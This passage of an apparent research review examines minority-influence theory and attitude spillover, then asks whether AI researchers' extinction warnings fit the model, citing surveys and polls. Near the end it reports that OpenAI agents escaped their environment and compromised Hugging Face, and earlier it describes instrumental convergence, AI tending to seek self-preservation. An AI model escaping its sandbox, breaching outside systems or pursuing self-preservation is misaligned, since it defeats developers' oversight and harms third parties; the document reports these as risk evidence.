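The experiment would need about 1,200 people, more than five times as many as took part in Alvaro and Crano's largest 1997 experiment. This assumes that pointing out the connection changes the message's effect by 0.8 points on the nine-point scale used earlier, with a standard deviation of 2. An 80% chance of detecting that change for one source would require about 200 people in each of four groups, two that read the message and two that don't. Testing the other source as well would add two more groups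 of the same size.

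## Has indirect change held up in later tests?

Before Alvaro and Crano ran their experiments, psychologists knew that minorities often have more influence on indirect measures than on direct ones. In 1994 Wendy Wood and four colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. It shows how common the pattern was, but it can't test Crano and Alvaro's explanation because it came out before the leniency experiments of 1996 and 1997.

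Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) summarize the findings in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*. People who had heard from a minority agreed with it more than people who had received no message. On the issue itself, the effect was small to moderate and about the same whether people answered in front of the source or in private. It was significantly larger on indirect measures, where people were hardly aware that their answers could put them on the minority's side. Majorities had more influence than minorities on the issue itself, both publicly and privately, but not on indirect measures.

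The 1997 experiments left open whether readers hold firm because of what others would think of them or because of what they would think of themselves. If they feared embarrassment, they should have agreed more in private, but their public and private answers were similar. Wood concluded that people resist because they themselves would know they had sided with a deviant group. This fits Crano and Alvaro's claim that readers avoid identifying with the minority, and it suggests that an anonymous questionnaire won't remove the resistance.

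Wood and colleagues saw the same motive in one of their 1996 experiments. Students who learned that a minority they did not want to resemble shared their opinion moved away from that opinion by interpreting the issue differently. The paper's other experiment, on majorities, included the statement "I would not approve of a friend who took illegal drugs". In a pretest, 69% of people took this to mean disliking the habit but staying in touch, while 31% thought of something harsher, such as ending the friendship or going to the authorities. People can therefore change their answer because they understand the question differently, and this could happen as easily with a related issue as with the focal one.

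The gap between direct and indirect measures also depended on who the minority was. It appeared when experimenters presented the minority as an unusual social group, such as gay students or an international feminist organization. When they described the minority only as a percentage, such as the 18% of people who hold some view, it had about as much influence on direct measures as on indirect ones. This pattern fits the leniency contract poorly. The in-group minority in the 1997 experiments was fellow students with an uncommon opinion, which is closer to the statistical kind. Many participants probably saw the feminists as outsiders, from whom Crano and Alvaro expect little indirect change. But the categories don't match exactly, since a gay student is also a fellow student.

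The meta-analysis also defined indirect measures broadly. Wood and colleagues give the example of a message that blames corporations for pollution, where the indirect measure is whether people disagree that individuals are to blame. This is nearly the same question in reverse. Influence on such a measure shows that people will concede a point when the question doesn't remind them who made it, but not that influence can spread between attitudes as different as those to gay soldiers and gun control.

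### The basic income experiment

Bohner and colleagues made the most direct attempt to repeat the 1997 result. They recruited 180 students at Bielefeld University in Germany and used an unconditional basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, as the focal issue. All the students first read short texts on four other topics. About a third then read five arguments against a basic income attributed to "a minority of 20%" of Bielefeld students, and another third read the same arguments attributed to "a majority of 80%". The control group read a short description of a basic income with no arguments and no mention of other students' views.

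The researchers had also mentioned Stuttgart University as a possible origin of the arguments, so that the students would think of the source as their own group. They chose the five of twelve arguments that 25 other people had found most convincing. One was that a basic income would be unfair to those who work and pay for it. The five averaged only between 5.2 and 6.2 on a nine-point scale of persuasiveness, so they were strong mainly compared with the other seven.

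The arguments worked, whoever made them:

| Source of the arguments | Average attitude to a basic income, from −100 to +100 | Distance from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Minority of 20% | −5.7 | 0.53 standard deviations |
| Majority of 80% | −8.6 | 0.58 standard deviations |
| No arguments | +25.1 | |

The researchers also used the kind of quick measure that Dickel's account requires. A word for the topic appeared on a screen for 0.3 seconds, followed by a Chinese character, and students immediately judged whether the character was pleasant or unpleasant. People's feelings about the word tend to affect their judgment of the character. Students who had read the arguments judged the characters more negatively after the words for a basic income, again with no significant difference between the two sources.

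Neither message changed attitudes toward the four other topics on either measure. Those topics were longer primary schooling, teaching children with mental disabilities alongside other children, online supermarkets, and quotas for women in senior management.

The experiment therefore failed to reproduce two parts of the model. Displacement requires that readers not change their attitude on the focal issue, but these students changed theirs as readily for a minority as for a majority. According to the model, this change should then have generalized to linked attitudes, but it did not.

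### Why might the replication have failed?

Poor memory for the source doesn't explain why students failed to resist the minority or why indirect change was missing. At the end, 35 of the 122 students who had read arguments couldn't say correctly whether these came from a minority or a majority; 19 didn't remember and 16 got it wrong. Students who never noticed the source couldn't have been made lenient or wary by it. But the 44 who correctly remembered that the arguments came from a minority still averaged −2.8 on a basic income, 28 points below the control group. On the other topics, the source had no overall effect even among students who remembered it.

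The choice of focal issue is a more serious problem. The leniency contract applies to people who disagree with the message, and many of these students probably already agreed with it. The control group was only mildly in favour of a basic income, and its answers varied widely. If those answers followed a bell curve, about a third of the group was already opposed. The students also had no strong common position for dissenters to challenge, whereas the progressive students in the 1997 experiments presumably had one on gay soldiers. Crano and Alvaro expect little resistance where attitudes are weak, so a defender of the model could say that it predicts the students' readiness to change their minds.

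Another reason, Bohner and colleagues suggest, may be that students in Germany care less about belonging to a university than students in the United States do. Students who don't care much about the group have no reason to distance themselves from its dissenters. Bohner and colleagues recommend that future studies select people who identify strongly with their group. The suggestion is reasonable, but they didn't measure how much these students identified with Bielefeld, and researchers could offer the same explanation after almost any failed test.

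The experiment provides very little evidence about leniency itself. The researchers didn't count objections, and they had no group that read the arguments from Stuttgart students, so nobody knows whether readers were gentler with their own group. They also asked participants to rate how persuasive the arguments were, which may have made a polite, uncritical reading less likely. In a 2007 study of minority influence, Baron and Bellman compared in-group with out-group sources and found a negligible difference. That counts against leniency more directly, because the model relies on readers treating the two kinds of minority differently.

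### How small an effect could it detect?

With about 60 people in each group, the Bielefeld experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. That was enough for the focal issue, a basic income, on which the minority's arguments moved attitudes by 0.53 standard deviations. But the experiment was far too small to test any one of the related issues, because attitudes on that issue would have had to move almost as far for the researchers to have a good chance of noticing.

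If the link between the two attitudes had a strength of 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, the related attitude should have moved by about 0.27 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would detect that shift about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 220 people per group. With a weaker link of 0.3, it would take about 600 per group.

In the second of Alvaro and Crano's 1997 experiments, only a difference of at least 0.56 standard deviations could reach significance. If the true effect were that large and carried over to the German topics, Bohner and colleagues would have had almost a 90% chance of finding it. They didn't find it, which is fairly good evidence against an effect as large as the one in 1997, at least for these topics, but doesn't rule out a small one.

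The topics may have had too little to do with each other. Answers on the four related issues were at most weakly correlated (−0.09 to 0.32), so averaging them mixes opinions that have little in common. Few people would expect someone who had turned against a basic income to think differently about ordering groceries online. Attitudes did not change on either of the two most promising issues. Quotas for women were the best candidate for generalization, because they were close to a basic income on the researchers' map and people thought that a change of mind on one might go with a change on the other. Teaching disabled children in ordinary schools was the best candidate for displacement, because it was also close on the map but people saw less of a connection.

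Bohner and colleagues point to other experiments in which change did spread between plainly connected issues. Cruz found that it spread between recycling and climate change but not between gun control and climate change. Brannon and colleagues found in 2019 that it spread between the use of antibiotics and of growth hormones, but not between a gluten-free diet and growth hormones. If this is the general rule, it counts especially against the leniency contract. Crano and Alvaro's model requires influence to reach issues whose connection people don't notice, since those are the issues on which readers have no reason to be on guard.

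### The search for displacement

The Bielefeld researchers were also testing their own theory. Dickel's account of suppressed change grew into the lateral attitude change model, which the group published in 2015. They use "lateral" for what this report calls related attitudes. The model covers any attempt at influence, whether by a majority, a minority or an advertiser, and tries to explain both displacement and generalization with the same few steps.

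Linne, Glaser, and Bohner (2024) give the example of a used-car dealer who praises an electric car. The customer's automatic reactions to the car, and to bicycles and buses, become more positive. People usually accept such reactions, so the change generalizes. A customer who distrusts the dealer rejects the new reaction to the car, and probably to the dealer's other cars, but has no reason to reject the new reaction to bicycles.

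As with the car-sharing leaflet, displacement can occur here without leniency. Distrust of the speaker can produce it, whereas Crano and Alvaro expect distrusted speakers to have little or no effect.

Researchers have had difficulty getting people to reject the information they are shown. In *Lateral Attitude Change: Stalking the Elusive Displacement Effect* (2020), Linne, Glaser and colleagues showed 471 participants good and bad product ratings across three experiments, then told some of them not to trust the information. The ratings changed opinions of the products and of similar products that nobody had rated. The warning reduced these effects, but opinions of the rated products still changed, so the result was weaker generalization. In a further study, Bohner and colleagues told participants to ignore pairings of one thing with pleasant or unpleasant things, but the pairings still influenced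 them.

For the 2024 experiment, Linne borrowed a method from Claude Steele and Thomas Ostrom, who in 1974 had people pass sentence in an imaginary criminal case and then told them that the judge had been extremely harsh. Linne had 124 students grade an essay about Freud or Pavlov, then told them that a professor had given it either 1.0, the best grade in the German system, or 3.7, close to the worst pass. The essays were mediocre, so both grades were meant to look absurd. The students then graded the same essay again, followed by a second essay by somebody else.

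If displacement had occurred, the professor's grade would have affected only the second essay. Instead it affected both. Displacement appeared only when the researchers set aside the 59 students who had changed their grade for the first essay and looked at the 65 who hadn't:

| Students | Gap in grades for the first essay | Gap in grades for the second essay |
|---|---|---|
| All 124 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
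| The 59 who changed their first grade | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| The 65 who kept their first grade | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Each gap is the difference between students who heard that the professor had given a 1.0 and those who heard 3.7. In the last row, which looks like displacement, the gap for the first essay is necessarily small because the researchers selected students whose grade had not moved. Students sorted themselves into the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Linne acknowledges this and calls for caution.

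A simpler explanation is that a student who has just given an essay a 2.3 may stick to it for consistency, but still conclude from the professor's grade that the department's standards are higher or lower than they had thought. They would then apply the new standard to the next essay. Steele and Ostrom explained their own result in roughly this way, as a shift in the scale that people judged by. This explanation doesn't require any link between attitudes to the essayist who wrote about Freud and the one who wrote about Pavlov.

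Results from the quick measure count against the suppressed change that the model assumes. Students sorted the essay writers' names together with words such as "intelligent" and "stupid", and their sorting speed was used to measure how competent each writer seemed to them. The model predicts that everyone's automatic reaction to the first writer will change, including that of students who then keep their grade. Those students showed no such change, so they may have had no reaction to the professor's grade of the first essay to suppress.

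The experiment is relevant to displacement but not to minorities or leniency, since students are unlikely to see a professor as a tolerated dissenter. An earlier dissertation, *Targeting one Attitude to Change Another* (Linne, 2021), reports six experiments with 1,024 participants on products, policies and values. Changing people's attitude to equality or to affirmative action also changed their attitude to several related policies. The last experiment comes closer to testing minority influence, because a right-wing populist whom most participants rejected tried to persuade them. The populist's message had more influence on topics it hadn't mentioned than on those it had.

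This is the pattern Alvaro and Crano reported for gun control, but their theory attributes it to leniency toward fellow group members, and people who reject a right-wing populist presumably don't regard one as a fellow member whom they owe a polite hearing. If the result is right, displacement can happen without leniency. A conservative source had a similar effect while also persuading more people on the topics mentioned. The evidence for generalization between similar things was strong, but Linne still found the evidence for displacement unconvincing across the six experiments and concluded that the model could not be kept in its current form.

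### Do people's political opinions move together?

All these theories assume that changing one attitude can change another. Political scientists have tested that assumption separately, with samples ten or twenty times as large and without studying minority influence. They start from a 1964 essay in which the American political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two ways opinions can be linked. In static constraint, knowing a person's opinion on one issue helps to predict their opinion on another. In dynamic constraint, a change in one opinion changes the other. Alvaro and Crano had only static evidence of a link when they chose gay soldiers and gun control as their two issues.

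Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, had people read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. Each piece took a libertarian line on a different topic: railways and other infrastructure, a flat income tax, health care for veterans, or the regulation of banks. The pieces shared the theme that government wastes money and distorts markets, so a reader persuaded about veterans' hospitals could easily apply the lesson to railways. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic. Coppock and Green ran the experiment with two online samples of the American public, recruited through MTurk and Lucid, and with an elite sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance.

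| Sample | Participants | Average correlation between topics | Shift on the piece's own topic | Shift on other topics | Second shift as a share of the first, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

Across the three samples, the pieces significantly changed answers on their own topic in 39 of 48 comparisons, and on other topics in 9 of 144. About 7 of the 144 would be significant by chance, and none of the 9 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With shifts measured in standard deviations, the pooled estimate of the effect on other topics was 1.4% of the effect on the pieces' own topics, with an interval from −8% to 6%.

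The experiment also bears on the model's account of delayed change. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, the effect on the piece's own topic was still significant, but opinions on the other topics had not shifted to match. If people gradually restored the balance between their attitudes, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

But these results are weaker evidence against links between attitudes than they seem. In the two public samples, opinions on the four topics barely correlated. Even if the 0.06 correlation in one sample came entirely from one opinion influencing another, the expected spillover would be at most about 6%, which is within that sample's interval. Opinions correlated more among the elites, at 0.22, but the spillover estimate for them is less precise, with an interval that extends to 26%.

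Coppock and Green's second experiment used more closely related issues, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. They asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and for half the participants they added "who have deeply held religious convictions" after "employers". Agreement rose by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale among 1,087 people, and by 0.41 points in a repeat with 2,954. The next questions were about officials who object to issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, and prayer in public schools. The added words had almost no effect on those answers. Only one of the eight differences just reached significance, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected from indirect change.

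In the larger sample, the average spillover was, by a rough calculation, at most about a quarter of the shift on employers, which is less than the correlations would have allowed. However, it isn't clear that anyone had changed their mind. People who read the longer question were answering about a narrower set of employers, and may have thought the same as the other participants about both sets. In that case there was no change of attitude to spread to school prayer.

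A third experiment avoids this problem. Coppock and Green repeated a study by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who had shown people a graph of income inequality in the United States. Stretching the graph's vertical scale made the same figures look like a dramatic rise. The share of people who believed that inequality had risen went up by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the repetition. Belief in the fairness of the economic system should have fallen as a result. It fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the repetition, but neither drop was statistically significant.

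All three experiments test the links between attitudes, not leniency. Crano and Alvaro might object that displacement happens only when people refuse to move on the focal issue, whereas most of these messages persuaded people. But the averages include readers who resisted the message, so if those readers had shifted on railways instead of on veterans' hospitals, the results for railways would have shown it. Readers may resist an opinion columnist for different reasons than they resist a fellow student, so the experiments don't refute the specific claim about in-group minorities. They do make it less plausible that every argument people take in puts pressure on a whole network of opinions.

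### Closer opinions and explicit reminders

Some experiments do find that change spreads. Coppock and Green mention one by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps about transgender rights and also changed their views on gay rights. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, tested more systematically where change should spread. They measured the political attitudes of two American samples, of 3,004 and 2,999 people, and used the answers to calculate how close each attitude was to every other. They then preregistered predictions of which other attitudes would move, and by how much, if they changed one.

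The researchers tried to change attitudes to terrorism or banking in the first experiment and to crime or banking in the second, but did not try to change a control group's attitudes. Other attitudes also changed, and those closest to the target typically changed most. These changes tended to accompany changes in the target attitude, as expected if one caused the other.

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's finding is the best support for an attitude network of the kind that Crano and Alvaro assume. It also fits the experiments that found no effect, since banking regulation and veterans' health care may have been too far apart in the network. But it supports generalization, because the target attitude changed and related attitudes changed with it. Nobody in these experiments had a reason to hold firm on the target, so the results don't show whether the related attitudes would have changed if the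 target hadn't.

Another possibility is that people would adjust their other opinions if the connection occurred to them. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, puts this as a trade-off between the discomfort of inconsistency and the effort of searching one's memory for opinions that no longer fit. In this account, a person reviews a related belief only if:

λ × (difference between the two beliefs)² > c × k

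Here λ is how much inconsistency bothers the person, k is the effort of the search, and c is a number up to 1 that gets smaller when something in the situation makes the connection easier to notice. Suppose beliefs run from 0 to 1, λ is 5 and k is 1. If two beliefs are 0.3 apart, the left side is 5 × 0.3² = 0.45. Without a reminder of the connection, c is 1 and the search isn't worth the effort. A reminder that lowers c to 0.4 makes it worthwhile. So does a difference of 0.5 even without a reminder, because the left side is then 1.25. Such a threshold could explain why Alvaro and Crano expect delayed change only after a sizeable indirect one.

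Keskintürk tested the idea on 2,414 Americans. Some saw the stretched graph of inequality, and others watched an animation about how hard it is for poor children to get ahead. Half of each group also read a sentence saying that some experts connect inequality with a lack of social mobility. Each treatment clearly changed beliefs about its own subject, but neither changed beliefs about the other, with or without the sentence. When people read the sentence, the estimated effects on the other subject were in the expected direction but too uncertain to mean much. With roughly 480 people in each of five groups, the experiment could reliably detect a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest spillover.

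When Keskintürk showed participants their own answers on the two subjects, most said the answers were consistent. In terms of the formula, they saw no difference to remove. A person who believes that inequality is rising and that social mobility is easy may see no tension between the two, even if an outsider would, in which case a reminder that the subjects are connected gives them nothing to correct. The same could be true of a student who opposes gun control and accepts gay soldiers. In the formal paper on the experiment, *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, Keskintürk suggests that people may update their beliefs largely within one domain at a time.

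Keskintürk also says that most researchers who look for such spillover leave their trials unpublished, because the results are usually mixed or negative. If so, published successes overstate the evidence for spillover. The problem could be worse for small experiments on minority influence, where only a large difference reaches significance and researchers can easily blame a failure on the choice of topic.

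People did become more consistent when they were told that they had contradicted themselves. In a further experiment, Coppock and Green selected participants who said they wanted a smaller government but also more spending on education. They pointed out the contradiction to half of them, then asked everyone about spending on five other things, including defence and health care. In this experiment, with 299 people, support for more spending was 0.17 points lower among those who had been challenged, on a scale from −1 to +1. When they repeated the experiment with 609 people, it was 0.15 points lower.

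Coppock and Green suspect that this is how politicians and activists come to hold such consistent opinions. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticize them whenever they deviate from the expected positions, so their opinions can be highly correlated even though changing one doesn't directly change another. This explanation would also change the leniency contract's account of what happens after people first hear a minority's message. A cyclist who has warmed to speed cameras but still opposes the helmet law might live with the mismatch until another member of the club asks how the two opinions fit together.

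## Do warnings from AI researchers meet the model's conditions?

Even if displacement is real, Crano and Alvaro expect it only from certain speakers and in certain audiences. In the AI case, the speaker would be a machine-learning researcher who gives an insider warning, a public warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The focal attitude would be how likely the audience thinks AI is to wipe out humanity, and the related attitude would be its view of regulation. Unless the model's conditions hold, there is no reason to expect a warning to change the audience's view of regulation without changing its estimate of the risk. The conditions hold to different degrees for other machine-learning researchers and for the general public.

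### Who counts as a fellow member?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Common Dreams, a news site, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", and said many colleagues privately feared that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had worked with other researchers at Anthropic, but was a stranger from the AI industry to most people who read the news.

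In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of American adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The question was about leaders, so people may have more trust in a researcher who resigns in protest. But even a reader who trusts Coxon has no particular reason to see him as a member of their own group, and so no particular reason to show him the leniency that in-group members receive in the model.

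Researchers may also see some of their colleagues as outsiders. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 9% of whom worked on AI safety, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Many arguments about extinction rely on this idea, so colleagues who use it may seem to belong to another field. David and Turner's work on feminists suggests that who counts as an outsider depends on which groups are being compared. Other AI researchers may see safety researchers as a rival camp at a machine-learning conference, but as colleagues when a politician attacks AI researchers in general.

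Researchers can also divide into groups by employer. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 77% of them at universities or research organizations. A majority thought that the technology industry had too much say over research priorities. Researchers who hold this view might treat a warning from a company's staff as coming from an out-group.

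### Are alarmed researchers a minority?

The answer depends on how worried a researcher has to be to count as alarmed. The best-known figures, now old, come from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates.

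AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% or 10% for each of four similar questions, so at least half the respondents gave 5% or more. It is less clear whether half gave 10% or more. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters because doing so hides their uncertainty and disagreement. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of answers named existential risk, while 10.6% were about malicious use and 8.8% about misinformation. Including answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment or general safety raises the existential risk share to at most 12%, since one answer could be counted in several categories. But this question can't show how many researchers take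 extinction seriously. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation because it is already here.

Field's results show how much the wording matters. 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

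The newest survey suggests that researchers' opinions have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In a 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should develop as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). Wanting AI to slow down is a stronger position than disagreeing that it should develop as quickly as possible, yet the stronger position had more support in 2026 than the weaker one had in 2024. However, the two surveys questioned different people, and some researchers may want a slower pace because of concerns about jobs or cybercrime.

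| What counts as alarmed | Source | Share of researchers | A minority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming existential risk as the main worry | O’Donovan and colleagues | 3.4% | Yes |
| Thinking that AI's risks outweigh its benefits | O’Donovan and colleagues | 9% | Yes |
| Giving at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction | *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* | 37.8% to 51.4% | Borderline |
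| Giving at least a 5% chance | AI Impacts | At least half | No |
| Wanting to slow or stop frontier development | Sandle | More than half | No |
| Thinking researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field | 77% | No |

A researcher who says that AI will probably kill everyone is therefore in a minority, but most of the group agrees that the danger deserves attention. Crano and Alvaro would expect this milder warning to change colleagues' minds about the danger itself, because it comes from a majority.

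The audience's impression of how many people hold a view may matter more than the actual number. Unlike participants in an experiment, researchers have to guess how many colleagues share a view from what those colleagues say. If Coxon is right that many people in the industry are privately afraid, their colleagues probably underestimate how common the fear is. Public statements with many signatures would correct that impression, and colleagues might then stop seeing the alarmed researchers as a minority.

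### Does the audience disagree?

The leniency contract covers only people who reject the message. In the Quinnipiac poll, published on 30 September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. If the message is that AI could threaten humanity, the model applies to about one American in four.

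Other pollsters asked different questions and got very different answers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared two weeks before the Quinnipiac results. In March 2026 YouGov found that 41% were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. The figure was 43% among people who had ever worked in the technology industry.

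Far fewer people think extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Comparing this with the Quinnipiac figure suggests that nearly half of Americans are concerned about extinction but don't expect it. They would agree with a mild warning but disagree with a drastic one, so a speaker's choice of words can determine whether the model applies to them.

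Even people who disagree with the warnings may not resist them much. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. People who think so little about a subject probably hold weak attitudes on it, so a good argument could change their view of extinction directly.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives therefore make up a growing share of the unconvinced, who might listen more leniently to a worried conservative than to a worried computer scientist. But at 44%, worried conservatives are hardly a small minority among conservatives.

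People who are unconvinced may also not hear the warnings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a discussion at Harvard University. Before it began, the audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. People who choose to attend such events mostly agree with the speakers already.

The condition is easier to meet among researchers. The 43% in Field's survey who called catastrophic risks overstated had presumably heard some of the arguments and rejected them. Researchers also have careers at stake, which should make them resist changing their views on extinction itself.

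### A warning or a call to stop work

Leniency also depends on the message not threatening the group's survival. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. The statement, as Field quotes it, said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't ask anyone to stop working.

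In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the 2025 statement.

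The field of machine learning would survive a ban on superintelligence, since most university researchers work on other things, but a company founded to build superintelligence might not. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at such companies pledge to pause their work if certain conditions are met, and treats this as a "personal risk" for them. A call to stop could therefore anger people in a company laboratory even if a university department would hear it politely.

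Many company researchers have nevertheless backed a milder request. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement leaves open whether anyone should use these tools to slow the research down. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Fortune (2026), one of their main concerns is the combination of AI that designs its own successors and AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended.

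Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November 2026, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay didn't threaten the company's existence. But Amodei isn't a good example of a dissenter, because Anthropic's employees have other reasons to go along with their chief executive, and researchers elsewhere may see him as a competitor.

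For the public, the threatened group could be the nation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Americans who believe this may see a call to stop as a danger to their country, and so be less patient with it than with a general warning.

### How have colleagues reacted?

A lenient audience can disagree with the speakers but shouldn't think less of them. Published reactions to the warnings are mixed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the chance of an AI catastrophe "effectively zero", in Field's words. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio but could still respect them.

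Other reactions come closer to derogation. Field observes that the online debate has become tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey because its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. His criticism of the questions may have been justified, but the label also places the people who wrote them in a separate camp.

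A more supportive response came in the same week as Coxon's resignation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that leading figures in the field had backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of possible extinction. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety since at least 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But people who share the speaker's fears have nothing to be lenient about, so their support doesn't show how the unconvinced reacted.

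Famous researchers who speak to journalists are a poor guide to what other researchers think. In Field's more informative survey, only 17% of experts agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. So most experts who think catastrophic risks are overstated seem to tolerate colleagues who study those risks. This is close to the attitude the leniency contract requires, though Field asked about the work and not the people who do it.

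### Which safety writings did researchers find convincing?

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical pieces written for, and generally by, people in their field, and gave the highest ratings to a series of essays by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They liked philosophical pieces less, and complained about speculation, a lack of empirical evidence and too much emphasis on existential risk.

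The pieces differed in content as well as authorship, so the apparent preference for messages from the in-group may have another explanation. Most of Steinhardt's series is about how AI systems change as they grow, and little of it is about extinction, so the researchers may have found less to disagree with. A talk by Gates, who was not a machine-learning researcher, was also among the favourites. Gates and Burns measured only whether the researchers liked the pieces, not whether the pieces changed their minds.

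Field's survey went further by measuring opinions before and after reading. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four texts:

| Author | Content |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, AI researcher and textbook author | Why AI might not do what people want |
| Bill Joy, computer scientist | A warning about several powerful technologies |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly a researcher at OpenAI | A dramatic scenario of the near future |
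| Will Knight, journalist | A news story about preventing misuse of AI, with no mention of extinction |

The experts rated Russell's text most favourably. After reading, they were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field's nine statements covered both the danger itself and related matters such as the value of safety work, and the experts' views did not clearly shift on either.

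The result does not support the leniency contract, but it is weak evidence against the model. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the difference between two texts would have to be nearly 0.9 standard deviations for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A before-and-after comparison is more sensitive but could still have missed a modest change.

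Some experts raised many objections. One wrote that a text offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that it extrapolated naively from a set of data points. But Field had asked them what they found implausible, so their answers don't show whether they would have objected unprompted. A better test would give everyone the same text, tell half of them that a machine-learning researcher wrote it and the other half that a philosopher did, and ask only what they had been thinking as they read.

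### Is extinction risk a matter of fact?

In the model, fellow group members have less of an advantage over outsiders on questions of fact than on questions of opinion. Whether AI poses a risk of extinction could be either kind of question.

Whether AI will cause human extinction is a question of fact rather than values. The evidence is also becoming easier to observe. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused part of its development work. People can check whether and how often such incidents happen. If the public sees the question as factual, researchers' outsider status isn't much of a handicap, and their warnings could change people's estimates of the risk itself. Among researchers, a colleague's warning would lose some of its advantage, and a government testing institute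 with no stake in the field might be more persuasive.

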